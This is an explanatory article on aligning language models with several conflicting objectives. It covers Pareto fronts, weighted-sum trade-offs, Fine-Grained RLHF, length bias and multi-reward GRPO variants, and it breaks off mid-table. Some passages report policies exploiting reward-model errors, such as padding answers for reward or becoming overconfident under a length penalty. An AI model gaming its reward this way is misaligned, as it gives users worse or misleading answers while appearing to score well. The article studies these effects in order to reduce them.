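# Aligning language models with several conflicting goals: policy libraries and adjustable trade-offs

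## Conflicting goals and the idea of a set of policies

Multi-objective alignment trains language models using a separate score for each quality people want in an answer. These qualities often conflict. An answer that covers every exception to a tax rule cannot also be two sentences long, and a model that refuses every doubtful request will refuse some innocent ones. In standard training, developers settle these trade-offs once for all users by combining the goals into a single number and training one model to maximize it. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which is often applied to problems such as running a water reservoir or a wind farm, often prepare many solutions with different trade-offs in advance and leave the choice among them until someone uses the system.

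### Training on a single score

A language model takes a prompt and assigns a probability to each possible response. In reinforcement learning, such a rule is called a *policy*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps that turn a raw language model into an assistant. Developers first fine-tune the model on example conversations, so that it answers a question instead of continuing with more questions. They then collect comparisons, in which a person or another model compares two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. They use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. In the last step, the policy generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of responses that scored well. The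 three steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

*Equilibrate RLHF* (2025), a paper on balancing helpfulness against safety, gives the usual training loss for the reward model. For a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where r is the score and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the preferred response scores 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores 2 points below, the loss is about 2.13. Training drives the loss down and so pushes the scores apart in the right order. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. That is harmless with one reward model and becomes awkward with several.

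A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that chases its score without restraint ends up with responses that exploit its errors. Developers therefore subtract a *KL penalty*, a cost that grows as the policy's response probabilities move away from those of the starting model. Writing π for the policy and π₀ for the starting model, training maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

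where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In practice the penalty applies token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the estimate: β times the difference between the log-probability that the trained policy gives the token and the log-probability that the starting model gave it. A token whose probability has doubled costs about 0.69β. The reward model's score arrives only once, at the end of the response. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model family whose recipe ChatGPT largely followed, already used such a per-token penalty, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives the reason: to limit over-optimisation of the reward model.

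The single reward r has to represent everything people care about. An annotator who marks one response as better has weighed its accuracy, tone and length without reporting how much each counted, and the reward model averages over many annotators' weightings without recording any of them. At best, Lambert writes, modelling preferences "compresses a multi-dimensional reward landscape into a single scalar function". For example, preference training has so often made models wordier that two popular automatic evaluations, AlpacaEval and WildBench, include a correction for length. Perhaps nobody training these models decided that users should get longer answers, and the models learned to write them because length was mixed into the single score with everything else.

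### Several scores for each policy

Suppose developers train one reward model for succinctness and another for completeness. Each response then gets a pair of scores, and each policy gets a pair of averages of those scores over its responses. With more objectives, the pair becomes a longer vector. The vocabulary for comparing such vectors is older than language models, and *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) sets it out in full.

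One policy *dominates* another if it scores at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of policies that no other policy dominates: to improve on one objective from there, something else has to give. Dominance leaves most interesting pairs unranked, because a terse policy and a thorough one each win somewhere. Ranking them takes a *utility function* u, which turns the vector of scores into one number saying how much a particular user values it. The simplest is a weighted sum,

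u(v) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d·v_d

in which the *preference weights* w are non-negative and sum to 1. Reducing the vector to a number in this way is *linear scalarisation*.

In a made-up example, policy A is terse and averages 0.9 on succinctness and 0.3 on completeness. Policy C is exhaustive and averages 0.2 and 0.9, while policy B averages 0.65 on both. None dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. If succinctness has weight w and completeness has weight 1 − w, the weighted score is 0.3 + 0.6w for A, 0.9 − 0.7w for C, and 0.65 for B regardless of w.

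| Policy | Scores | Utility at w = 0.2 | Utility at w = 0.5 | Utility at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.42 | 0.60 | **0.78** |
| B | (0.65, 0.65) | 0.65 | **0.65** | 0.65 |
| C | (0.2, 0.9) | **0.76** | 0.55 | 0.34 |

Solving for the crossing points shows that C is best when w is below about 0.36, B is best between about 0.36 and 0.58, and A is best above that. These three policies therefore include the best available option for each of the infinitely many possible weights. Hayes and colleagues call such a collection a *coverage set*, meaning that it contains a best policy for every utility function under consideration. If the utility functions are all weighted sums, it is called a *convex coverage set*. A *policy library* is a finite set of policies kept ready for use, whether or not it contains a best policy for every utility function.

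The example also shows that weights describe behaviour poorly. Moving w from 0.40 to 0.55 changes nothing, but moving it from 0.58 to 0.59 cuts completeness from 0.65 to 0.3. Hayes and colleagues make the same point about power stations, where doubling the weight on output may not come close to doubling the output. The effect of the weights also depends on how each reward model is scaled. If completeness scores ran from 0 to 10 and succinctness scores from 0 to 1, equal weights would in effect ignore succinctness. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert list this calibration problem among those still unsolved in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, an essay sympathetic to the multi-objective approach. The pairwise loss does not help with calibration, because it compares responses only within one objective.

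Researchers often grade a whole set of policies by its *hypervolume*, which is the size of the region of score space that the set dominates, measured from a chosen reference point. With two objectives, it is an area. From the reference point (0, 0), A and C together cover 0.39, and adding B raises the area to 0.5475. The number depends on the reference point, though. Measured from (0.2, 0.3), A and C cover no area, because each only equals the reference on its weaker objective. Hayes and colleagues advise against relying on hypervolume because it doesn't correspond to anything a user would recognise as value, and because one extra policy at a far end of the range can inflate it even if nobody wants that policy.

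### A balanced policy that no weighting selects

Now suppose that the only trained policy between A and C is not B but D, at (0.5, 0.55). D is more complete than A and more succinct than C, so neither dominates it, and it belongs to the Pareto front of these three policies. Its weighted score is 0.55 − 0.05w, which is higher than A's only when w is below about 0.38 and higher than C's only when w is above about 0.54, so no weight gives D the highest score.

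In a plot of the scores, D lies below the straight line from A to C. A weighted sum can only select policies on the convex outer edge of the set, so no weighting selects D. At the same succinctness, D would need a completeness score of just over 0.64 for any weighting to select it. The convex coverage set therefore contains only A and C. Adding D to them still raises the hypervolume from 0.39 to 0.465, but the increase doesn't benefit any user whose preferences are a weighted sum. For this reason, Hayes and colleagues consider hypervolume inapplicable when utility is known to be linear.

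Another way to get a result between A and C is to toss a coin for each prompt and answer with A on heads and C on tails. The average scores are (0.55, 0.6), which beats D on both objectives. Such mixtures are standard. Hayes and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Vamplew and others: if random choice among policies is acceptable, mixing the policies that are best under some weighted sum is enough to reach the best achievable averages for any utility function that rises with each score. On this view, D is unnecessary and the dent in the front hardly matters.

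But a user who asks for a balanced answer never gets one from the coin toss. Half the answers are terse and incomplete, the other half are exhaustive and long, and only the average scores are balanced. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the utility function is applied before or after averaging. For example, the utility could be the lower of the two scores, which suits someone who needs both qualities at once. For simplicity, we assume that each policy scores the same on all its answers.

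| | Average scores | Lower score of the averages | Average of each answer's lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | (0.5, 0.55) | 0.5 | **0.5** |
| Coin toss between A and C | (0.55, 0.6) | **0.55** | 0.25 |

The last entry is the average of 0.3 for an answer by A and 0.2 for an answer by C, which is 0.25. The two ways of calculating utility therefore favour different policies. If a return is the total reward from one run of a policy, then the utility of the average return, u(E[v]), is called the *scalarised expected return* (SER), and the average utility of the individual returns, E[u(v)], is called the *expected scalarised return* (ESR). The two are always equal when u is a weighted sum, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. They can differ when u is nonlinear. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives a more extreme example,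 in which one policy's average return is 50% higher than another's on both objectives, but its utility is zero in every run.

Hayes and colleagues use a commuter to explain the choice between the two. If the employer is relaxed about hours, early days make up for late ones and the average journey is what counts. If every late arrival brings a fine, each journey has to be good. The strict employer is the better comparison for someone reading a chatbot's answer, because each question gets one answer and a long reply today does not make up for an incomplete one yesterday. The company that runs the chatbot may well care about the average instead, since its computing bill depends on total length over millions of answers. One system can involve both kinds of interest. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *It's a matter of timescale*, using the example of three employees who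 share tasks that expose them to toxins. A dose can do harm within a day, over a month or over years. Each timescale leads to a different optimal work schedule, and Mertens and colleagues found no existing method that handles all three together.

Linear scalarisation thus has a narrower fault than the usual complaint suggests. It can reach good averages for language models, which choose their responses at random anyway, but it cannot express a preference for balance within each answer. It may even produce a random choice between A's and C's kinds of answer when nobody intended one. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model multiplied by exp(score/β). Suppose A's, C's and D's kinds of answer are equally likely under the starting model. At a weight of about 0.46, A and C tie and lead D by 0.05,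 so a β of 0.01 makes D's kind of answer about 150 times rarer than either of the others.

### Whether one number could be enough

The general case for keeping the scores apart comes largely from Peter Vamplew, a computer scientist at Federation University Australia, and various co-authors. *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues, 2018) examined the ethical, legal and safety-based frameworks proposed for constraining AI systems. These frameworks differ considerably, but all require a decision-maker to consider several factors that may conflict. *Reward is Enough*, by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, later proposed that maximising reward is enough to account for all intelligence. In response, *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) disputed the assumption that the reward could be a single number.

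Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, restated the argument with language models in mind. They reason that a reinforcement learning system depends heavily on its reward, so omissions or wrong weightings in the reward will affect its behaviour, and such errors are common. Separate objectives keep each value visible and let a user or operator change the balance when the model runs, without retraining. They also give a starting point for serving groups of people who disagree.

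A commenter on the essay by Smith and colleagues raised an obvious objection. If a system computes a vector of values V and then applies a function S to it, one can simply say that it does ordinary single-objective learning with the objective S(V). For a fixed utility function and a single answer, this seems right. As Lambert notes, one prompt and one completion make up a complete episode in standard RLHF. Developers who want balance within each answer can therefore compute the lower of the two scores for every response and hand that number to an ordinary training run, and of the policies A, C and D, this reward would favour D. They do not even meet the technical obstacle that Hayes and colleagues describe for longer tasks, where a non-linear utility does not split into what has happened so far plus what is still to come, and many standard algorithms rely on that split. (Conversations of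 many turns bring the obstacle back.)

Decision theory also gives some support for using a single number. The Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that anyone whose choices under uncertainty meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if maximising the average of one numerical utility. Lambert doubts that the preferences gathered for RLHF meet those conditions, since they change with how an interface displays the options and the order in which annotators work. Even so, the theorem doesn't limit how complicated the utility can be, so it could be "the lower of the two scores".

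The objection leaves two practical benefits intact. The same commenter noted that a person can inspect the vector and change the function S on the fly, neither of which is possible with a single objective, however elaborate. Hayes and colleagues illustrate the value of inspection with a household robot that breaks a vase. With a single reward, the robot can report at most that swerving would have lowered its reward by 3.451 points. With separate objectives, it can report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. The owner can then tell whether the robot was wrong about the risk or about what the owner cares about.

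Hayes and colleagues also describe what happens when engineers have to choose the balance between goals before training. The engineers guess at a reward, train, check the behaviour, then adjust the reward and retrain until the result seems acceptable. They see only the balances they happened to try, and they make choices that belong to the people affected. Hayes and colleagues cite two studies on engaging a wet clutch, part of a vehicle's transmission, quickly and smoothly. The earlier study combined speed and smoothness into one reward and got acceptable results. The later one tried several utility functions and found better policies. This is one engineering problem with two objectives, so it proves little about chatbots, but it shows that engineers can settle for an acceptable policy when a better one exists.

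The case for multiple objectives therefore rests mainly on uncertainty about the utility function u. Developers rarely know the right u, and it can vary even for one person, who may want one sentence on a phone and three pages at a desk. If developers knew u, and it were the same for every user and occasion, one well-built reward would be enough for single answers.

### Choosing the balance before training or after

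Methods divide mainly into single-policy and multi-policy. A *single-policy* method takes the utility function as given and trains one model for it, while a *multi-policy* method trains for many possible utility functions and lets someone choose among the results later. Hayes and colleagues recommend single-policy methods when the utility function is fully known and unlikely to change. They recommend multi-policy methods when it is unknown, when it may change, or when people can recognise a good trade-off but could not write a formula for it. They call the last case *decision support*, because the system presents the possible trade-offs and the user chooses one.

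By this definition, the leading laboratories still mostly use single-policy methods, even when they train many models along the way. Lambert describes a recent recipe in which developers train separate experts, each by further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in one domain, and then train a final model to imitate all of them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 used nine experts, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 each used more than ten. These experts specialise in subject areas and skills, which developers aim to combine in the final model. The trade-offs between goals in that model are fixed, as in any other single model.

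The simplest multi-policy method repeats standard RLHF for each chosen set of preference weights. Each time, developers replace the single score r in the training objective with the weighted sum of the reward models' scores and run the whole reinforcement learning stage with its KL penalty. Researchers call this *MORLHF*, for multi-objective RLHF, and use it as the baseline for methods that need less compute. It is a natural reference for quality because it trains a model specifically for each balance. But like other methods that use linear scalarisation, it can miss optimal trade-offs on non-convex parts of the Pareto front, and a user whose weights fall between two trained settings has to use the nearest model.

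The main problem with training a separate model for each weighting is the number of runs. With weights in steps of 0.1, two objectives need 11 runs, three need 66, four need 286 and five need 1,001. Vamplew and colleagues (2024) note that a model based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values would have ten objectives. That would take 92,378 runs on the same grid. They also note that most existing algorithms are efficient only for small numbers of objectives, and that research usually uses two to four. Kong, Yang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Optimization* (2025). They say that single-policy methods must retrain from scratch for each new utility function, and that training many policies is too inefficient for large language models.

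The grid somewhat overstates how many training runs a library needs. In the example with A, B and C, eleven runs would have found at most three different policies, and a developer who knew where the crossing points were would have needed only three runs. The recipes with nine or more experts also suggest that a rich laboratory can afford about ten specialised runs, though probably not a thousand. Whether a library is practical therefore depends largely on how many policies it needs and whether developers can make the intermediate ones without training them.

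Conflict between goals also makes each training run harder. Training moves a model's parameters in small steps, and each objective has its own gradient, the direction of steepest improvement for that objective. Adding the gradients with preference weights gives a compromise direction, but *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this direction may improve one objective and worsen another even when a different step would improve both. The paper's method works directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with a separate set of pairs for each objective and no reward model. At each step it computes the weighted direction, adds a correction that favours the objectives making least progress, and caps each objective's share in the correction at the weight the user gave it. Without the cap, the correction could push the model toward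 a goal the user had marked as minor. In tests on summarisation and safety with models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, the method reached better trade-offs than earlier approaches. It still produces one model for each set of weights, so it can improve the models in a library but doesn't reduce the number needed.

Kong and colleagues see promise in another group of methods, which train a few policies and then combine them to fit different preferences. They acknowledge that combined policies can do worse on particular preferences than policies trained for them, and that combining parameters may work for compatible goals but fail for competing ones. Vamplew and colleagues cite the argument by Ramé and others that learning a full Pareto set explicitly may be impractical for very large models, and that developers should instead fine-tune one expert model per objective and interpolate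 between the experts' parameters when a user asks for a particular balance.

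## Short answers against complete ones: question answering and reasoning

The conflict between short answers and complete ones is among the easiest to measure, because anyone can count words and a reader with the source material can list what an answer leaves out. Researchers have mostly handled it by scoring each quality separately, adding the scores with fixed weights and training one model on the total. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early and unusually well documented case, a model that answers factual questions. More recent work applies the same method to reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer.

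### Marking errors instead of picking a winner

In standard RLHF, annotators choose the better of two answers. Wu and colleagues instead had them mark the errors in a single answer, and called the method Fine-Grained RLHF. Their dataset, QA-FEEDBACK, consists of ambiguous factual questions, each with passages that contain the relevant information. Its reference answers average about 65 words. They fine-tuned T5-large, a small Google language model, on human-written answers to 1,000 of the 3,853 training questions. The model then answered the rest, and annotators marked three kinds of error: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; facts that were wrong or unsupported by the passages; and missing information.

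Annotators agreed reasonably well on whether a sub-sentence (a stretch of text between commas or semicolons) was irrelevant and whether a sentence contained a false fact, but they rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. Wu and colleagues therefore trained three reward models that work at different scales. The relevance model gives each sub-sentence +1 if it finds no error and −1 otherwise. The factuality model does the same for each sentence. The completeness model gives one score to the whole answer and was trained on pairs of answers in which one left out less than the other.

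The reward for the token at position t is

r_t = Σ_k Σ_j 1(t = T_j^k) · w_k · R_k(x, y, j) − β · log( P_θ(a_t | s_t) / P_init(a_t | s_t) )

Here k indexes the three reward models, and j indexes the segments into which model k divides the answer y to the prompt x. T_j^k is the position of the last token in segment j. The indicator 1(t = T_j^k) is 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere, so the reward includes each score only at the end of its segment. R_k is the score from reward model k, and w_k is that model's weight. The last term is the KL penalty for token a_t, where s_t is the prompt and the text so far, P_θ is the model in training, and P_init is the starting model.

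Wu and colleagues set the weights to 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. The weights do not sum to 1, but their overall size affects only the relative strength of the KL penalty. A one-sentence answer with two relevant sub-sentences and no false facts earns 0.3 for relevance at the comma between them. At the full stop it earns another 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 times its completeness score. Ordinary RLHF would give the whole answer a single reward at the end.

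For comparison, the same annotators also ranked pairs of answers in the usual way, and Wu and colleagues trained a second model on those preferences. Both kinds of annotation took about six minutes per question. On 200 test questions, human judges found the Fine-Grained model's answer more complete than the preference-trained model's in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. The Fine-Grained model also made fewer factual and relevance errors. The preference-trained model produced more irrelevant and repetitive text than the model it had started from.

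The overall judgments were closer. Judges preferred the Fine-Grained answer on 61 questions (30.5%) and the other answer on 49 (24.5%), a gap that chance could easily produce.

Automatic scores show the same pattern. The factuality model detected no error in 75% of the starting model's sentences, 78% after preference training and 82% after Fine-Grained RLHF. For relevance, the figures were 51%, 48% and 51% of sub-sentences, so the separate relevance reward prevented a decline but brought no improvement. The human judgements are better evidence, because the automatic scores come from the reward models that Wu and colleagues used in training, which gives their method an advantage.

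### Why relevance and completeness compete

Wu and colleagues then changed only the relevance weight and trained the model again for each setting.

| Relevance weight | Sub-sentences judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 110 |

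One test question was about French involvement in the American Revolutionary War. All three models described the secret French supplies, the 1778 treaty and the later help from Spain and the Dutch. The middle model added a sentence on Britain's declaration of war against France, four days after France announced that it recognized the United States. The third model added the names of two treaties to that sentence. The extra detail might be useful to a student writing an essay, but not to someone who only wants to check a fact. Wu and colleagues read 30 sets of answers and found this general pattern of increasing detail in 24.

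They explain the conflict in terms of precision and recall. Relevance is a kind of precision, the share of the answer that bears on the question, and completeness is a kind of recall, the share of the useful information that the answer includes. Including background material from the passages tends to raise recall and lower precision.

The reward formula also favours long answers in a less obvious way, because each true sentence adds to the factuality reward. If a true sentence from the passages has two sub-sentences and the relevance model judges both irrelevant, the sentence gains 0.5 for factuality and loses twice the relevance weight. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the net reward is −0.3 at a relevance weight of 0.4, −0.1 at 0.3 and +0.1 at 0.2. At the lowest weight, adding such sentences therefore raises the total reward even if they do nothing for completeness.

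Wu and colleagues removed one reward model at a time and measured the results on a separate set of 500 questions. These results fit this account.

| Reward models in training | Sub-sentences judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | 102 |
| No relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 179 |
| No factuality | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 78 |
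| No completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, the model copied large parts of the passages. When asked how much it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that capsized in 2012, it described the wreck and the salvage and gave the total cost of the disaster twice. Without the factuality reward, it answered in one sentence that raising the ship had cost about $2 billion, but the passages give that figure for the whole disaster, including compensation and scrapping. Removing the completeness reward changed answer length much less than removing either of the others, perhaps because the factuality reward already encouraged the model to include more.

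The competition was also visible during training. The relevance score rose quickly for about 250 steps and then fell, while completeness fell and then rose, until the scores settled. Where they settle depends on both the weights and the reward models' errors. The relevance model classified about 70% of sub-sentences correctly. Wu and colleagues examined 20 of its mistakes, all of which concerned background information. The model was therefore least reliable at separating useful context from padding, the distinction that matters to a user choosing between a short and a long answer.

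### When length passes for quality

Separate scores give developers a way to reward completeness without rewarding padding. A single preference score mixes the two and can depend heavily on length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three preference datasets. On WebGPT, a dataset of long-form answers, training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the gain in reward remained when they compared answers of similar length. That share was 27% on a set of dialogues and 53% on technical questions.

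They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for a model trained with the real reward model. On the dialogues, the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges were language models imitating human annotators and may favour longer answers, but that cannot fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on the dialogues.

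Part of the bias comes from the preference data, which slightly favoured longer answers in all three sets. Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data so that the longer answer won no more often than the shorter one. The reward model stopped favouring length, but its accuracy in predicting human choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. On that dataset, the reward model seems to have learned mostly to prefer longer answers.

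Length also affects how far people trust an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's explanation and estimate how likely its answer was to be correct. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects of the multiple-choice questions, so they could hardly check the content. Trust is not quite the same as preference, however, and people do not always prefer the longer answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a public collection of 140,000 chatbot comparisons to build a test set of cases in which people preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted response.

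Attempts to remove reward models' bias towards long answers can overcorrect. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school mathematics problems with three answers each: a correct one of about 171 words on average, a padded version of about 477 words, and an incorrect one of about 184 words. An unbiased model would choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often with and without padding. An older reward model favoured the padded version. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove this bias, penalised padding so heavily that they sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

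A direct penalty on length can make a model more confident and less accurate. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and subtracted a fixed amount from its reward for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Its multiple-choice score did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty was responsible. Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one shortcut from a reward leaves the pressure to exploit others that are correlated with it. The model may also have dropped hedges and qualifications because they add length.

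Scoring length separately does not solve the problem either. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, tested ODIN, which trains one reward for quality and another for length, on prompts unlike those in its training data. Answer quality, as measured by a stronger reward model, still fell during reinforcement learning. Combining an ordinary preference score with scores for several attributes, such as correctness and verbosity, did better in that test. But when the scores were used only to pick the best of many answers, the combination did worse than the preference score alone because the attribute scores were too weak. Training both kinds of score on top of one shared network fixed that weakness.

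### Correct and brief: how adding rewards can erase their differences

In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, so scoring correctness doesn't require a learned reward model or an annotator who might favour length. Correctness still conflicts with brevity, because long working helps a model solve hard problems but every extra token costs money and takes time. Developers therefore often give one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under a length limit.

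Many of them train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and GRPO turns the reward r of each response into an *advantage*:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Comparing responses with each other removes the need for a second network to estimate the expected reward. With several rewards, researchers usually add them first and then normalise the total. For example, in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) gave equal weight to scores for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, and passed the combined score to GRPO.

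*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, showed that this order of operations can erase the difference between earning one reward and earning both. Suppose the model writes two responses, and each can earn 1 point for being correct and 1 for being short. In one group, one response earns nothing and the other earns 1 point for being short, so the totals are (0, 1). The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, which gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. In another group, the totals are (0, 2). The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the advantages are again −0.71 and +0.71. The model is therefore pushed as strongly towards a short, wrong answer as towards a short, correct one.

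| Response 1 | Response 2 | Total rewards | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages with separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, long | Wrong, short | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Wrong, long | Correct, short | (0, 2) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (−1.41, 1.41) |
| Correct, long | Wrong, short | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Liu and colleagues propose a fix, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), shown in the last column. It normalises each reward separately within the group, then adds the results, with optional weights. Finally, it normalises these sums across the whole training batch so that the updates do not grow with the number of rewards. In the (0, 2) group, correctness and brevity each contribute ±0.71, and the sum is ±1.41. In the (0, 1) group, both responses are wrong, so correctness contributes nothing. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning,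 proves that, in general, normalising after summation discards all information about how a total divides among the rewards.

The bottom row of the table shows a case that GDPO does not fix. One response is correct but long and the other is short but wrong, so the two goals conflict directly, and with equal weights GDPO gives no training signal either. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger groups avoid this, and they expect non-zero advantages for three responses with, for example, correctness rewards of (1, 1, 0) and brevity rewards of (0, 0, 1). But whenever each response earns exactly one of two yes-or-no rewards, the two sets of normalised values are equal and opposite, so they cancel. A developer who wants the model to learn from such groups has to specify which goal matters more.

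Separate normalisation also gives more weight to rare outcomes, and this effect may matter more in practice. Suppose that one response in a group of 16 is correct and eight are short. In a plain sum, being correct and being short add the same amount. After separate normalisation, the advantage for being correct is almost four times the advantage for being short. Late in training, when nearly all responses are short, a single overlong one gets an equally large negative value. However, *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation amplifies random noise when the rewards in a group barely differ.

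Leaving out the division also separates (0, 1) from (0, 2), and some developers do so for other reasons. But more distinct signals are evidently not enough to make training work. When Liu and colleagues tried this on a task that required the model to call software tools in a fixed format, none of the model's outputs had the right format, compared with 76% after ordinary GRPO and 81% after GDPO.

Their main test of brevity used three small open models and a limit of 4,000 tokens. The table shows the results on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of responses over the limit.

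| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures, but training for shorter answers made every model less accurate on these hard problems. Across five mathematics benchmarks and three models, GDPO produced fewer overlong responses than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, tied in one and slightly less accurate in four. The AIME has only 30 problems, so differences of two or three points there are weak evidence by themselves.

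### Putting correctness first

Liu and colleagues found that lowering the weight on length, a natural remedy when shorter answers are too inaccurate, hardly worked for the 7-billion-parameter model. Reducing the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 percentage points, and not always upwards. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. Keeping under a limit is much easier than solving competition problems, and at equal weights the models reached almost the full length reward within about 100 training steps. Correctness dropped during those steps and then partly recovered.

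Changing the reward itself did work. A response now earned the brevity point only if it was also correct, so a correct short answer earned 2 points, a correct long one 1, and a wrong one nothing. This replaces the weighted sum with a non-linear utility function. With this rule and GDPO, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 57.7% on the AIME, above its original 55.4%, with 12.3% of responses over the length limit. GRPO with the same rule reached 53.3%, with 29.2% over the limit. The weights also became more useful, because lowering the length weight now steadily increased overlong responses.

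*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that GDPO still merges the rewards before it updates the model. Merging them can hide conflicts between the parameter changes that each reward would make. In *ORPG* (September 2026), Fang, Zhao and colleagues present Objective-wise Reconciled Policy Gradient, which computes a separate gradient for each reward and then combines the gradients.

When the gradients for correctness and brevity point in opposing directions, ORPG removes the part of the brevity gradient that works against correctness:

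g′_brief = g_brief − (g_correct · g_brief / ‖g_correct‖²) · g_correct

In two dimensions, suppose the correctness gradient is (1, 0) and the brevity gradient is (−0.5, 1). Their sum is (0.5, 1), which halves the progress on correctness. After the correction, the brevity gradient is (0, 1) and the sum is (1, 1), so correctness advances as fast as it would alone. When the gradients agree, ORPG partly evens out their sizes. If one is nine times as large as the other, the adjusted ratio lies between 9 and 3, and it is closer to 3 the more closely the directions match.

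Fang and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and averaged the results over five mathematics benchmarks. With responses limited to 8,192 tokens, the original model scored 65.5% and used 3,165 tokens on average. ORPG scored 66.7% with 2,554 tokens, 19% fewer. GRPO and GDPO cut length by more than half, to 1,568 and 1,392 tokens, but their accuracy fell to 60.7% and 59.3%.

The gradient rules explain little of that difference. When Fang and colleagues switched both rules off and just added the two gradients, accuracy was still 66.0%, and responses were shorter, at 2,400 tokens. Adding the gradients is equivalent to adding the advantages first, as GDPO does, except for a safeguard that limits the size of each update. The larger cause is probably that both this version and the full method compare lengths only among the correct responses in a group, so a wrong answer earns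 no reward for being short. Liu and colleagues had used much the same idea to get their best AIME accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model.

The gradient rules had a larger effect in a second experiment, which gave helpfulness and harmlessness equal priority. ORPG scored 5.59 for helpfulness and 6.90 for harmlessness on the experiment's two reward models, compared with 5.19 and 6.70 for the plain sum of gradients. Most of the gain came from evening out the gradients when they agreed. Fang and colleagues recorded no conflicts between the two gradients during training with the plain sum.

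They also cut the mathematics responses off at smaller budgets and scored whatever the model had written by then.

| Method | Accuracy at 2,048 tokens | Accuracy at 4,096 tokens | Accuracy at 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.8% | 53.7% | 65.5% |
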